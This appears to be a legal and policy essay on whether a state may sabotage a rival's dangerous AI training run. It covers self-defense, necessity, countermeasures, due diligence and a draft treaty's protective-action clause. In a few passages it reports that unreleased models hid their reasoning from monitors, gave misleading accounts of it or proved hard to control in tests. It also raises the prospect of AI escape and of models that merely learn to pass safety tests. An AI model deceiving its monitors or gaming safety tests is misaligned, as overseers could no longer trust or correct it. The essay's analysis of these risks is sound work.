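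An estimate can also be correct without being reasonable. In May METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which had rated the risk from automated research as very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's reviewers said they would probably have rejected the conclusion if they had seen only the report. They accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests. A government that had relied on the original report would have been right by luck and might still have failed a reasonable-belief test. State B's estimate of 0.1 percent could likewise be correct but unreasonable.

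Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for automating AI research may be getting harder to measure. This is partly because models now do so well on Anthropic's best tests of these abilities that their scores are little guide to how much more they can do.

Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to seize control. A good result on a safety test may mean only that training taught the model to pass it. AI companies' safety claims are too imprecise for outsiders to verify or disprove, so Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Publishing the evidence would also help outsiders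 judge State A's claim, but State A might hesitate to publish details that would help other countries build the model it fears.

Even people who share their evidence may still disagree. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, had 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics examine one another's arguments for eight weeks. Afterwards the median worried participant still put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20 percent, and the median skeptic put it at about 0.1 percent. That gap is wider than the one between States A and B. AI has advanced enormously since then, and some participants may have changed their minds. But they argued in good faith and had nothing to hide, which is unlikely to be true of two rival governments.

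Experts could reject a claim by State A that disaster was certain, or a claim by State B that it was impossible. But if State A puts the risk at 10 percent and State B puts it at 0.1 percent, nobody can yet show that only one of those figures is reasonable. A state that claims self-defense has to prove its case, so this uncertainty counts against State A.

### Warnings from State B's own engineers

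Suppose that on day 20, thirty engineers on State B's project write to State A that the training run is unsafe. Similar doubts already exist inside private companies. The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or given the people monitoring them a misleading version of it.

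The engineers' letter would deserve serious attention because they have worked with the system and are risking their careers, and perhaps their freedom, by writing it. The letter would make it hard for State B to claim that State A had invented the danger to hold back a rival. State B would also have to explain why it disagreed with its own experts, and if it refused to investigate, its estimate of 0.1 percent would start to look unreasonable.

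State A would learn much less from the letter about how likely a disaster was. The people Mills spoke to are anonymous, and the article gives no probabilities. Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Much of their concern is about releasing models to the public, whereas State A objects to training one at all. An Anthropic spokesperson did tell Axios, however, that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". State A would also have to account for the engineers who did not write, since those who consider the project safe have no reason to send a letter to a foreign government.

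A numerical estimate of AI risk may not apply to a single project. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a former manager of Benton's who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent. Although this resembles State A's estimate, it apparently concerns AI development as a whole. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted in November 2025 under the name evhub, Hubinger considered most current models "pretty well aligned" and was mainly worried about future ones. If a total risk of 10 percent were spread evenly over 20 large training runs, each run would carry a risk of about 0.5 percent, which State A would find intolerable and State B would accept.

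### The case for letting State A act

State A's best moral argument is that its people would bear the risk of a project they never agreed to and had no vote on. Benton warns that AI developers will expose the public to unprecedented danger if they continue as they are, and State A could say the same of State B.

If a man loads one bullet into a ten-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and points the gun at a stranger's child, a bystander may knock the gun out of his hand before he pulls the trigger, even though it probably won't fire. The bystander may still do so if the man sincerely believes the revolver has a thousand chambers, because the man has no right to decide how much danger other people's children should face. If the two governments are in a similar position, State B should have to show that its project is safe enough, and a reasonable doubt about its estimate of the risk is a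 reason to stop.

One possible mistake is also much worse than the other. If State A stops a harmless project, State B loses equipment and months of work but can begin again, whereas if a dangerous project continues, millions of people may die and humanity may never regain control. State A may not be able to get conclusive evidence in time, since the clearest proof would be the AI's escape. One researcher told Mills that AI systems smarter than people would be able to "trick us successfully", in which case the tests might look reassuring until it was too late to act.

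These are strong reasons for State B to pause but weaker reasons for State A to fire a missile, partly because the man with the revolver is doing nothing useful, while most activities that carry some risk for foreigners also have benefits. Examples include flying airliners, running reactors and studying viruses. If every government could use force to stop any foreign activity that exceeded its own limit on risk, the most cautious government would set the limit for all the others.

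A missile strike would also impose risks on people without their consent. It could kill people in the data center and hospital patients who depend on its computers, and it could start a nuclear war that would kill people in dozens of other countries. Those deaths would be as irreversible as deaths caused by AI. State A's own argument therefore justifies only measures that create far less risk than they remove. Briefly cutting the data center's power might qualify if the hospitals had backup systems, but a missile strike on a nuclear-armed state probably would not.

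### Why the most alarmed state should not decide

If State A could strike based on its own estimate, so could every other government. Nobody could prove such an estimate false, so a government that wanted to attack could justify it with little more than a well-written report and the support of a few alarmed scientists. A state losing a race to build advanced AI would have a motive to call the leader's project reckless, destroy it, and catch up while the leader rebuilt.

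Fear and rivalry can also be hard to separate. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that other countries might attack the United States to stop it from gaining overwhelming power through AI, even if such power turns out to be technically impossible. They suggest that the United States could reassure its rivals with costly signals, which are actions that convey its intentions because they require sacrifice.

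State A could use the same idea to show its concern is sincere, for instance by halting its own training runs of similar size. A government that refuses to let its neighbor run a risk above 0.01 percent can hardly justify running a larger one itself. Halting its runs would not prove its estimate was right, though, and a state that was far behind might give up little by doing so.

State A might also know too little about the project to judge it well. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a rival may be unable to assess an AI system's capabilities from outside. A reply posted below their article, defending MAIM, proposes a clear red line at a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Such an effort would probably take months, and other states could detect it. Governments could then have their spies look for an activity already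 under way instead of having to predict what a finished model might do. But State B would have no duty to respect the line unless it had agreed to it, and whether states could reach such an agreement is a separate question.

Even if every government were honest and well informed, letting each one decide alone would produce too many strikes. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in 2016, calling the problem the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each judges separately whether it is a good idea, the action happens if even one of them wrongly decides that it is.

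Suppose ten states could each destroy the data center, and the project is in fact safe enough for all of them. Each state studies the evidence independently and has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it must strike. The chance that at least one of them bombs the project is then 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. With twenty states, it is 64 percent. In reality, governments share intelligence and read the same scientists, so they would often make the same mistakes, and adding states would raise the chance by less. But the state that strikes will still tend to be the one with the highest estimate of the risk, and the highest of many estimates is probably too high.

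Different tolerances for risk have a similar effect. If all ten states agreed that the risk was 0.1 percent, one state with a limit of 0.01 percent could still decide to strike.

State A should therefore treat other governments' restraint as evidence. If nine capable states have seen the same intelligence and decided not to attack, they may have noticed a flaw in State A's reasoning. They may also be afraid of State B, or hoping that State A will take the risk for them, so their restraint does not prove that State A is wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position generally give weight to what the others think, for instance by acting only if a majority would.

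The curse applies to State B as well. If ten states can build the model and each decides for itself whether building it is safe, the state with the lowest estimate of the risk is likely to build it first, and the lowest of many estimates is probably too low. An attack by State A might sometimes correct that mistake, but a right to attack would add the errors of the most alarmed government to those of the most optimistic one. The curse is therefore a reason for states to decide jointly rather than for either State A or State B to rely on its own judgment.

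### Luban's and Doyle's criteria for preventive force

Some scholars would allow preventive force under strict conditions. In the 2004 article *Preventive War*, the philosopher David Luban rejected a general right to use such force because too many states would qualify. Two rivals that feared each other could both claim the right, which would give each a new reason to attack first.

Luban would make an exception for the likely victims of a rogue state. By "rogue state" he means a militaristic state with an ideology that favors violence, a record of acting on it and a growing capacity to do harm. He thinks an attack by such a state can be so probable that its intended victim may treat it as imminent even if it is not close in time.

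State B has a growing capacity to do harm, but it meets none of Luban's other conditions. It has no violent ideology or record, and a 10 percent chance of an accident is very different from a near-certain attack. His criteria are meant to identify dangerous governments, so State A can hardly use them to justify sabotaging a peaceful government's AI project, even a dangerous one.

In *Striking First* (2008), the political scientist Michael Doyle proposed four standards that suit the case somewhat better. Lethality is the number of people who would die if the threat came true, and likelihood is the probability that it will. Legitimacy depends on whether the response is proportionate, necessary and carefully deliberated. Legality concerns whether the state causing the danger is breaking the law, and how lawful the proposed response would be.

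State A's case is very strong on lethality, since it fears 80 million deaths, but weak on likelihood. Evidence of a government's hostile intentions usually helps to show that an attack is likely, but there is none here, and the remaining evidence is the disputed 10 percent. State A's legitimacy would depend on what it did. By day 210 it might have shown its evidence to other governments, offered joint inspections and exhausted every peaceful option, but a missile strike would still be hard to call proportionate when it could start a nuclear war. State A's case is also weak on legality, because State B has broken no agreed limit on training runs and bombing the data center would breach the UN Charter unless an exception applied.

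Doyle also wants states to take their case to the Security Council before they act alone, and to answer to it afterwards. In a response printed in the same book, the law professor Harold Koh preferred a flat ban on unilateral preventive force, because governments could too easily abuse flexible standards. His concern is especially serious for State A, whose argument would rest mostly on its own scientists' estimates of lethality and likelihood.

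## If self-defense fails, could necessity or countermeasures excuse the sabotage?

State A has two other arguments under the law of state responsibility. The plea of necessity excuses a state that breaks a rule to avert a grave and imminent peril. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a state takes to make another state stop its own breach. Neither argument requires an armed attack. Necessity does not even require State B to have done anything wrong, so it seems to suit a dispute about an accident.

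### The conditions of necessity

Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) sets out the plea. State A would have to meet all of these conditions:

- An essential interest is in grave and imminent peril.
- Breaking the rule is the only way to protect that interest.
- The act does not seriously impair an essential interest of State B or of the international community as a whole.
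- The rule that State A breaks does not itself exclude the plea.
- State A did not contribute to the emergency.

The Commission drew these conditions narrowly because governments had abused the necessity defense. When Germany occupied Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, its chancellor told parliament that "necessity knows no law".

*Necessity in International Law* (Manton, 2016) describes the plea of necessity as allowing a state to breach an obligation owed to a "less imperilled State". This fits States A and B awkwardly, because if State A is right about the training run, State B is in just as much danger, and the sabotage would save State B's people too. If State B is right, nobody is in danger and it loses its data center for nothing.

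### The *Torrey Canyon*

The most encouraging example for State A is Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*. In March 1967 the Liberian tanker ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and spilled oil that threatened the English coast. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. It gave no legal justification, but stressed that the danger was extreme and that it had tried everything else first. No government protested, and states later concluded a treaty to cover similar emergencies. The International Law Commission cites the episode in support of the plea of necessity, even though Liberia had not wronged Britain.

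But anyone could see the oil, and the ship was already a wreck, so its owner lost little in the bombing. The bombing also took place at sea, not on Liberian soil. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an unmanned barge full of servers on the high seas, running an escaped system that its owner had given up on controlling. State B's data center, by contrast, is on State B's territory, and State B wants to keep it.

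### Hungary's plea in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*

The leading case on necessity is closer to State A's situation, because it concerned a disputed prediction about an unfinished project. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build dams and locks on the Danube, including a dam at Nagymaros in Hungary and a power plant at Gabčíkovo in what is now Slovakia. Hungary suspended its work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it that October. It pleaded a "state of ecological necessity", fearing among other things that the Nagymaros dam would erode the riverbed downstream and damage the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. Slovakia, which took over the dispute when Czechoslovakia split up, replied that Hungary was exaggerating and that engineers could fix most of the problems.

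In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that necessity is part of customary law and that Hungary had an essential interest in its environment, but it rejected Hungary's plea. Uncertainty about the effects of the dams, however serious, could not by itself establish a peril, and most of the damage Hungary feared was distant as well as uncertain. Hungary also could have dumped gravel into the river to protect the bed, or purified river water for Budapest, even though purification would have cost more. And Hungary had helped to create the situation, because it had asked for the work to go faster early in 1989 and then stopped work three months later.

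Both governments had submitted extensive scientific evidence, and the judges said they did not need to decide whose was better. In effect, unresolved scientific doubt counted against the state that pleaded necessity. State A could expect the same treatment if both states' scientists presented equally careful reports.

Like State A, Hungary could get good evidence of the danger only by letting the project go ahead. In June 1989 a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences wrote that a trustworthy forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were complete. State A could argue that waiting for such evidence is tolerable with a dam, whose ecological effects are slow, but not with an AI system that might escape within hours. That is a good reason for a future court to treat the AI case differently, but State A would still lack that evidence.

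### How much uncertainty can the plea bear?

The Commission's commentary, finished four years after the judgment, is somewhat less strict on this point. The Commission accepts that informed experts may disagree about whether a peril exists and how close it is, particularly on environmental questions and the safety of large structures. Some uncertainty about the future does not necessarily defeat the plea, provided the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

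Much depends on whether the evidence must show that the disaster would happen or only that there was a risk of it. Suppose a crippled ship full of chlorine is drifting toward a harbor, and decades of tide records show a 10 percent chance that it will hit the breakwater tonight and gas the city. If the coastal state towed the ship away without its flag state's permission, few people would reject a plea of necessity on the ground that the ship would probably have missed. The ICJ judgment leaves some room for the view that a risk is enough, since the court wrote that "peril" evokes the idea of risk. But the court also wrote that imminence goes far beyond possibility, and that a distant peril counts as imminent only if it is "certain and inevitable".

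State A probably fails on either reading. If the disaster itself must be nearly certain, a 10 percent chance is far too low. If a well-founded risk is enough, State A has nothing like the tide records, because its figure is the product of three contested guesses about a model that does not yet exist. The plea would be much stronger if State B's own engineers reported on day 209 that the system was about to shut down foreign power grids.

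The requirement that there be no other way is also hard to meet. An alternative counts even if it is more expensive or less convenient, and it may involve working with other states or through an international organization. On day 0, State A would fail this condition for the same reason it fails the last-resort requirement of self-defense. On later days, it would again have to show that sabotage would work.

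State A must also not have contributed substantially to the emergency. State B could argue that it did if State A's companies sold State B the chips, or if State A's own rival project pushed State B to hurry. Publishing a few research papers would probably not count as a substantial contribution, but racing State B for years might.

Even a successful plea would protect State A only until the peril ended, when the original obligation would apply again. State A might also have to pay for State B's lost months of computing, since Hungary conceded that it would owe compensation even if its plea succeeded.

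### Does the plea extend to force?

Necessity and countermeasures very probably could not excuse a missile strike. Under Article 26 of the Commission's articles, no defense can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot set it aside even by treaty. Most international lawyers think the ban on force is such a rule. The judges in the Nicaragua case quoted an earlier statement by the Commission calling the Charter's ban a conspicuous example.

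A minority thinks that only the ban on aggression, the gravest kind of force, is peremptory. The Commission's list of clearly accepted peremptory norms gives this view some support because it includes aggression but not every use of force. Roberto Ago, who shaped the Commission's early work on state responsibility, discussed in 1980 whether necessity might excuse limited actions on foreign soil that fell short of aggression. One of his examples was neutralizing a source of trouble that threatened to spread across a border. In 1999 Belgium defended NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia before the ICJ partly by pleading necessity, but the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the plea.

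The minority view makes some sense. Burning out a few power supplies with malware is very different from invading a country, and it seems excessive to say that no emergency could ever excuse such sabotage. Another difficulty for this view is that, according to the Commission's commentary, the plea is not intended to cover conduct that other rules already regulate, particularly the use of force. The Charter has its own exceptions for emergencies. If a state that had suffered no armed attack could plead necessity instead, the conditions in Article 51 would hardly matter.

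The second objection is stronger because it applies whether or not the ban on minor force is peremptory. It also bears on the *Caroline* affair, which the International Law Commission regards as a case of necessity rather than self-defense, from a period when the law on force had a quite different basis. A plea that might have excused Britain in 1837 may therefore be unavailable to State A today.

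The minority view would not cover a missile strike, because the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression expressly includes bombardment of another state's territory. At most, the view might excuse sabotage that did slight physical damage and hurt nobody.

### Countermeasures

State A might instead argue that State B is breaking the law. If it can prove this, it may temporarily stop performing some of its obligations toward State B. In 1981, for example, the United States and other Western governments reacted to martial law in Poland by suspending Polish and Soviet airlines' landing rights, disregarding the notice periods in their aviation treaties.

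Countermeasures may not involve force. They must be proportionate to the injury, reversible as far as possible, and intended to make the other state comply, not to punish it. Locking State B's computers and offering the key in return for compliance would be closer to a lawful countermeasure than erasing the model. Before acting, State A must normally call on State B to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate.

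The notice requirement would defeat much covert sabotage, because State B, once warned, would disconnect its computers or copy its files. The Commission allows an exception for urgent measures needed to preserve a state's rights, such as freezing assets that the other side is about to move. The United Kingdom goes further, saying that a state responding to a covert cyber operation need not always give warning. That position is less helpful to State A because State B is training its model at a publicly known site.

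Even a state that has been wronged can lose its case if its response is disproportionate. After Hungary abandoned its part of the Danube project, Czechoslovakia built a substitute dam on its own territory and diverted 80 to 90 percent of the river. The International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's main defense and agreed that it had broken the treaty. But the court also rejected Czechoslovakia's main defense, holding that the diversion was not a lawful countermeasure because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the Danube.

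A sincere mistake would not protect State A either. The Commission warns that a state taking countermeasures acts "at its peril" if it is wrong about the other side's breach, and that the same is true of the other defenses, including self-defense and necessity. This supports the strict view of mistaken beliefs, although it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's willingness to judge necessity by the evidence available at the time.

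### Does State B have a duty to prevent the disaster?

State A therefore needs to identify a rule that State B has broken. Corn and Jensen, in the Lieber Institute's series, found that developing AI would rarely be a prohibited intervention. The best remaining candidate is the duty to prevent serious harm to other countries.

The International Court of Justice gave an early statement of this duty in the Corfu Channel case of 1949. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than forty sailors died. The court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships, though the court did not find that Albania had laid them. It said that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

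The same judgment contains a warning for State A. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure evidence. The court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty and rejected Britain's self-help argument, so even a deadly wrong did not entitle Britain to investigate by force.

The Pulp Mills case of 2010 shows how the duty applies to a lawful industry. Argentina sued Uruguay over two mills planned for the river between them. The judges said that a state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory from causing significant environmental damage to another state. This standard, called due diligence, requires the state to adopt appropriate laws and enforce them vigilantly, but not to guarantee a result. The state must also assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may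 cause significant harm across a border.

Uruguay had failed to inform Argentina properly before authorizing the mills, but Argentina did not prove that the working mill was causing unlawful pollution. The court declared that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties and considered that declaration a sufficient remedy. It did not order Uruguay to dismantle the mill.

The court broadened the duty in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. According to Withers' *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change*, a law firm's summary, the duty binds all states and arises from a risk of significant harm as well as actual harm. Governments must regulate private companies as well as their own agencies. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* reports that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole, at least for the climate and other parts of the environment.

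It is less clear that the duty covers AI. A system that shut down hospitals might kill millions without harming the environment. The rule in the Corfu Channel case is broader, but Albania knew about the danger in that case, while State B sincerely denies that its project is dangerous. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from the human right to life that states must address threats to life that originate on their territory, including threats from AI development, even when the victims live abroad. An article in Just Security says that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow the development of AI agents on their territory. Israel and New Zealand have doubted that any binding duty of due diligence applies to cyber operations.

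If the duty applies, State B cannot escape it just by pointing to its low estimate. In separate 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm, the International Law Commission defined a significant risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm. A 0.1 percent chance of killing 80 million people would seem to qualify. State B may therefore have duties even under its own estimate, so the two governments' disagreement matters less here than it does for self-defense.

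By analogy with dams and factories, due diligence might require State B to commission an independent assessment before day 30, test the model during the run, guard it against theft and keep the ability to shut it down. State B might also have to share the main results with other governments, consult those at risk and warn them at once if it began to lose control of the model. Luo (2026) recommends combining due diligence with compute governance, meaning oversight of the computing power that AI systems need. Luo writes about hostile AI operations below the threshold of force, but the same tools would help a government know who was training which models.

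These duties would not necessarily require State B to cancel the run. If it assessed the danger carefully, consulted State A in good faith and still concluded that the risk was 0.1 percent, it might have fulfilled them. Because due diligence concerns conduct, the disaster could still happen even if State B complied. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) looks to nuclear energy and other industries for ways to compensate victims of AI accidents, including strict liability, under which the responsible party pays even if it took proper care. Such a scheme could compensate survivors but would do little for people who died.

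Countermeasures also face a timing problem, because under the Commission's articles a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event only when the event occurs. State B would therefore not breach a duty to prevent the disaster until it was too late for countermeasures to help. It could much earlier breach its duties to assess the risk and to consult, so State A's best complaint on day 30 would be that State B had started the run without doing either.

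State A might also not be entitled to take countermeasures. If State B owes the duty to the whole world, every government may demand that it comply, but the Commission left open whether an uninjured state may take countermeasures. Before any disaster, State A would have to explain why State B's failure to consult injured State A in particular. That would be easier if State B had ignored State A's specific requests for information.

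### The precautionary principle

State A could try to invoke the precautionary principle to make up for the gaps in its evidence. The principle says that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible harm. It seems to fit State A's situation, and states adopted a version of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration.

The precautionary principle strengthens State A's demand that State B be careful. State B could not refuse to assess the model just because nobody had proved it dangerous. But the version in the Rio Declaration concerns environmental damage and calls for cost-effective measures, and lawyers still disagree about whether the principle is a binding rule of customary law. Withers reports that the 2025 climate opinion treats precaution as a guide to interpreting states' other obligations. In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina argued that a precautionary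 approach required Uruguay to prove that its mill was safe, but the judges held that it did not shift the burden of proof.

The precautionary principle does not permit a state to break other rules. A government may act cautiously by regulating its own laboratories or refusing to sell chips, but it needs a separate legal basis to damage a foreign laboratory.

If State A must take precautions against the dangers of the training run without being certain of them, it must do the same for the dangers of sabotage. A missile strike could start a nuclear war, and malware could spread beyond its target. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Western governments attributed to Russia's military, was aimed at Ukraine but spread around the world and disrupted shipping, drug manufacturing and other businesses. Malware that State A designed for State B's AI chips might likewise disable hospitals in a third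 country.

The same concern limits the defense of distress, which covers a captain who breaks the law to save lives. The captain cannot use it if the act is likely to create a comparable or greater peril. The Commission's example is a damaged nuclear submarine that might contaminate the port where it seeks refuge. State A would have to weigh the danger created by its sabotage against the danger posed by the AI project, which favors small, reversible measures.

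### What these routes could cover

| State A's action | Plea of necessity | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending an aviation or trade treaty | Unlikely to be the only way | Yes, if State B has broken a duty owed to State A |
| Pausing the run remotely without damage | Only if strong evidence shows that disaster is near | Possibly, if State B has broken such a duty and the pause is not force |
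| Erasing or corrupting the model | Only if strong evidence shows that a pause would not work | Unlikely, because the damage is hard to reverse |
| Destroying chips | Only on the minority view, if the damage is slight | No |
| Bombing the data center | No | No |

State A would have its best case for a countermeasure if State B started the run on day 30 without any risk assessment and refused to answer questions. After demanding an assessment and offering talks, State A might lock the computers without harming them and promise to unlock them once State B complied. It would still face arguments that no duty of due diligence covers AI, that State A was not the injured state, and that a long shutdown amounted to force. If State A won all three arguments, it would still have to unlock the computers once State B produced a proper assessment, even one that again put the risk at 0.1 percent.

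Necessity could excuse a longer interruption, but only if State A had much better evidence than it does. If the system were already attacking power grids and State B could not stop it, State A might lawfully disconnect the data center from abroad for as long as the danger lasted. By then, State B might well agree to the disconnection, in which case State A would not need an excuse.

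## Could states agree on the danger threshold in advance?

State A has had trouble justifying sabotage partly because State B has broken no agreed limit on training runs. If both governments had accepted a limit beforehand, State A could point to a breach instead of defending its 10 percent estimate. They could also have agreed on what other states may do about a breach.

The most explicit attempt to write such a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from November 2025. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to delay superintelligence until developers can build it safely. They imagine a coalition led by the United States and China, and offer the text as an illustration that negotiators would have to revise. They concede that governments do not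 yet have the political will to adopt it.

### Numbers in place of a judgment of danger

The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations (elementary calculations). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no approval. Suppose State B's data center has the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and uses half of it. The training run would pass the limit in under six hours, and by day 210 it would have used about 770 times the permitted amount.

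With a limit like this, nobody has to decide whether 10 percent or 0.1 percent is the better estimate, just as nobody has to prove that a road was busy to fine a driver for speeding. The governments would still have to agree on where to set the limit, which would be difficult because they tolerate different levels of risk. But they could bargain before either had spent billions on a particular project, and State B might accept a limit it considered too strict if its rivals had to obey it too.

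A limit on what a model can do might be preferable, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes a similar problem with MAIM's red line of fully automated AI research, because a model's abilities can grow after its main training. The essay recommends earlier lines that outsiders can monitor, such as the concentration of chips in data centers. Arms control has also relied on measurable limits that don't mark the exact point where danger begins. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

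The number of operations used to train a model is a cruder measure of its danger than kilotons are of an explosion's size. The draft cites estimates that developers need only a third as many operations each year to reach the same level of capability. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today could be matched in a little over four years with fewer than 10^22, and its developer would not even have to report it. The draft therefore also restricts AI research, a far more intrusive step than counting chips.

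Under the draft, AI development that exceeds the limits without authorization also "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Suppose a weather agency uses 2 × 10^24 operations to train a model that forecasts hurricanes. An agency in a coalition country could seek an exemption for safe uses, but the draft gives an agency outside the coalition no procedure for rebutting the assumption, even with proof that its model only forecasts storms. State A would not have to prove what State B intends, but assuming a hostile purpose does not make training a weather model an armed attack.

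### Article XII step by step

Article XII of the draft agreement authorizes "Protective Actions." It states that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten every party, and that self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter may therefore require them to act early. Parties to a treaty may agree on how to interpret it, but their interpretation is authoritative only if every party shares it. The Charter has 193 parties, so a coalition of 60 could not change what Article 51 means for the others.

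A party may act without the coalition's permission if it has "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is carrying out prohibited AI activities or "imminently intends" to. Because of the presumption about intent, State A would have to prove only how many operations the training run used or soon would use, not that the model might escape. "Imminently" refers to the prohibited activity, not the disaster. State A could easily satisfy this condition on day 30, although it would fail most tests of imminence under the existing law of self-defense.

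State A could support its claim with satellite photographs, records of chip sales and measurements of the site's power supply, all of which other governments could check. This evidence would show how much computing power State B had, but not how it was using it. The same chips might be running finished models for customers. According to the draft, inspectors would probably need physical access to tell what the chips were doing, and a state outside the agreement has no duty to give it. "Credible evidence" also sounds like a lower standard than the "clear and convincing" evidence that O'Connell proposed for self-defense.

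The response must be necessary and proportionate, and force is a last resort, so except in an emergency a party must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. After that it may sabotage the project by cyber operation, seize chips, or destroy hardware by military attack. It may not use the occasion to overthrow a government or annex territory. It must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is looser than the existing law on conduct in war. That law would still apply, so State A could not use the draft to excuse excessive deaths among hospital patients who depended on the data center.

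The attacker must issue a public statement when the attack begins, or as soon as security permits. The statement must give the attack's purpose, its targets and the conditions on which the attacker will stop. State B would then at least know how to end the attack. But the attacker does not have to publish its evidence, and a state using malware could argue for months that security did not yet permit a statement.

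The parties also promise not to treat a protective action as aggression or as a justification for force, and not to respond with reprisals or sanctions. If State B kept this promise, State A's missile would not start a war. However, the promise covers only actions that meet Article XII's requirements. State B would have to decide whether the strike that destroyed its data center had been a last resort, and it could sincerely conclude that it had not.

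After an attack, the coalition's Executive Council reviews whether it was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If it was not, the Council may reprimand the attacker, call for sanctions or make the attacker give up AI hardware. The draft does not mention compensation for the state that lost its data center.

### When the United States and China disagree

The Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and can act only if both agree. If the United States bombed a Chinese data center, the Council could not condemn the attack without the United States' own vote. China would have the same protection if it bombed an American data center. The review would therefore have the most force against countries outside the Council.

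The draft gives a party accused of a breach 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. These deadlines are meant to be short enough that other parties will wait before using force. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. Such an inspection also requires the Council's consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own site. The draft therefore makes it procedurally easier to bomb a suspected data center in either country than to inspect it, because Article XII lets each party use force without the others' agreement.

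It would be safer to let any party demand an inspection but require a joint decision before anyone used force. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly follows this approach to inspections. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, though governments have been reluctant to request one.

The draft has other safeguards that a veto would not remove. Inspectors would already have access to declared data centers, and both countries would keep using satellites and spies. But the inspectors' access depends on continued cooperation, and the authors acknowledge that no agreement can stop a party from doing what it considers necessary for its own security. If the two leading AI powers fell out over a training run, each would again rely on its own judgment of the danger.

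### Can a treaty make the strike lawful?

The answer depends on whether State B has consented.

| State B's position | Has it consented to protective actions? | Would the draft make a missile strike lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Party that accepts the strike when it comes | Yes | Probably |
| Party that objects when the strike comes | In advance only | Disputed |
| Former party | Before it withdrew | Doubtful |
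| Never a party | No | No |

In a few treaties, states have consented in advance to the use of force. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity, but only if its assembly of heads of state decides to. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus is a more worrying precedent, because it allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey each to "take action" alone if they could not agree on a joint response to a breach. Turkey invoked this right when it invaded in 1974 after a coup backed by Greece's military government. Cyprus denied that "action" included force, and the Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention.

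Article XII expressly mentions military action, so it would avoid the dispute about wording, but it would not settle whether State B may withdraw its consent. Lawyers disagree about whether consent given by treaty survives an objection on the day of the attack. Advance consent would be of little use if a government could cancel it as soon as it wanted to break the limit. But it seems extreme to make a government accept a missile strike because a predecessor signed a treaty 20 years earlier.

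The draft also applies Article XII to states that have left. A party may withdraw on 12 months' notice, during which it must hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips, but it remains open to attack afterwards. Withdrawal normally ends a state's obligations unless the treaty provides otherwise. This draft does, which gives State A an argument, but a state's agreement seems much harder to treat as consent if the state can never withdraw it.

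State A has no such argument if State B never joined. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not breach it by building nuclear weapons. If almost every state accepted the limit on training and treated it as binding on everyone, a customary rule might develop that bound State B too. State B would then break the law by exceeding the limit, but this would still not be an armed attack.

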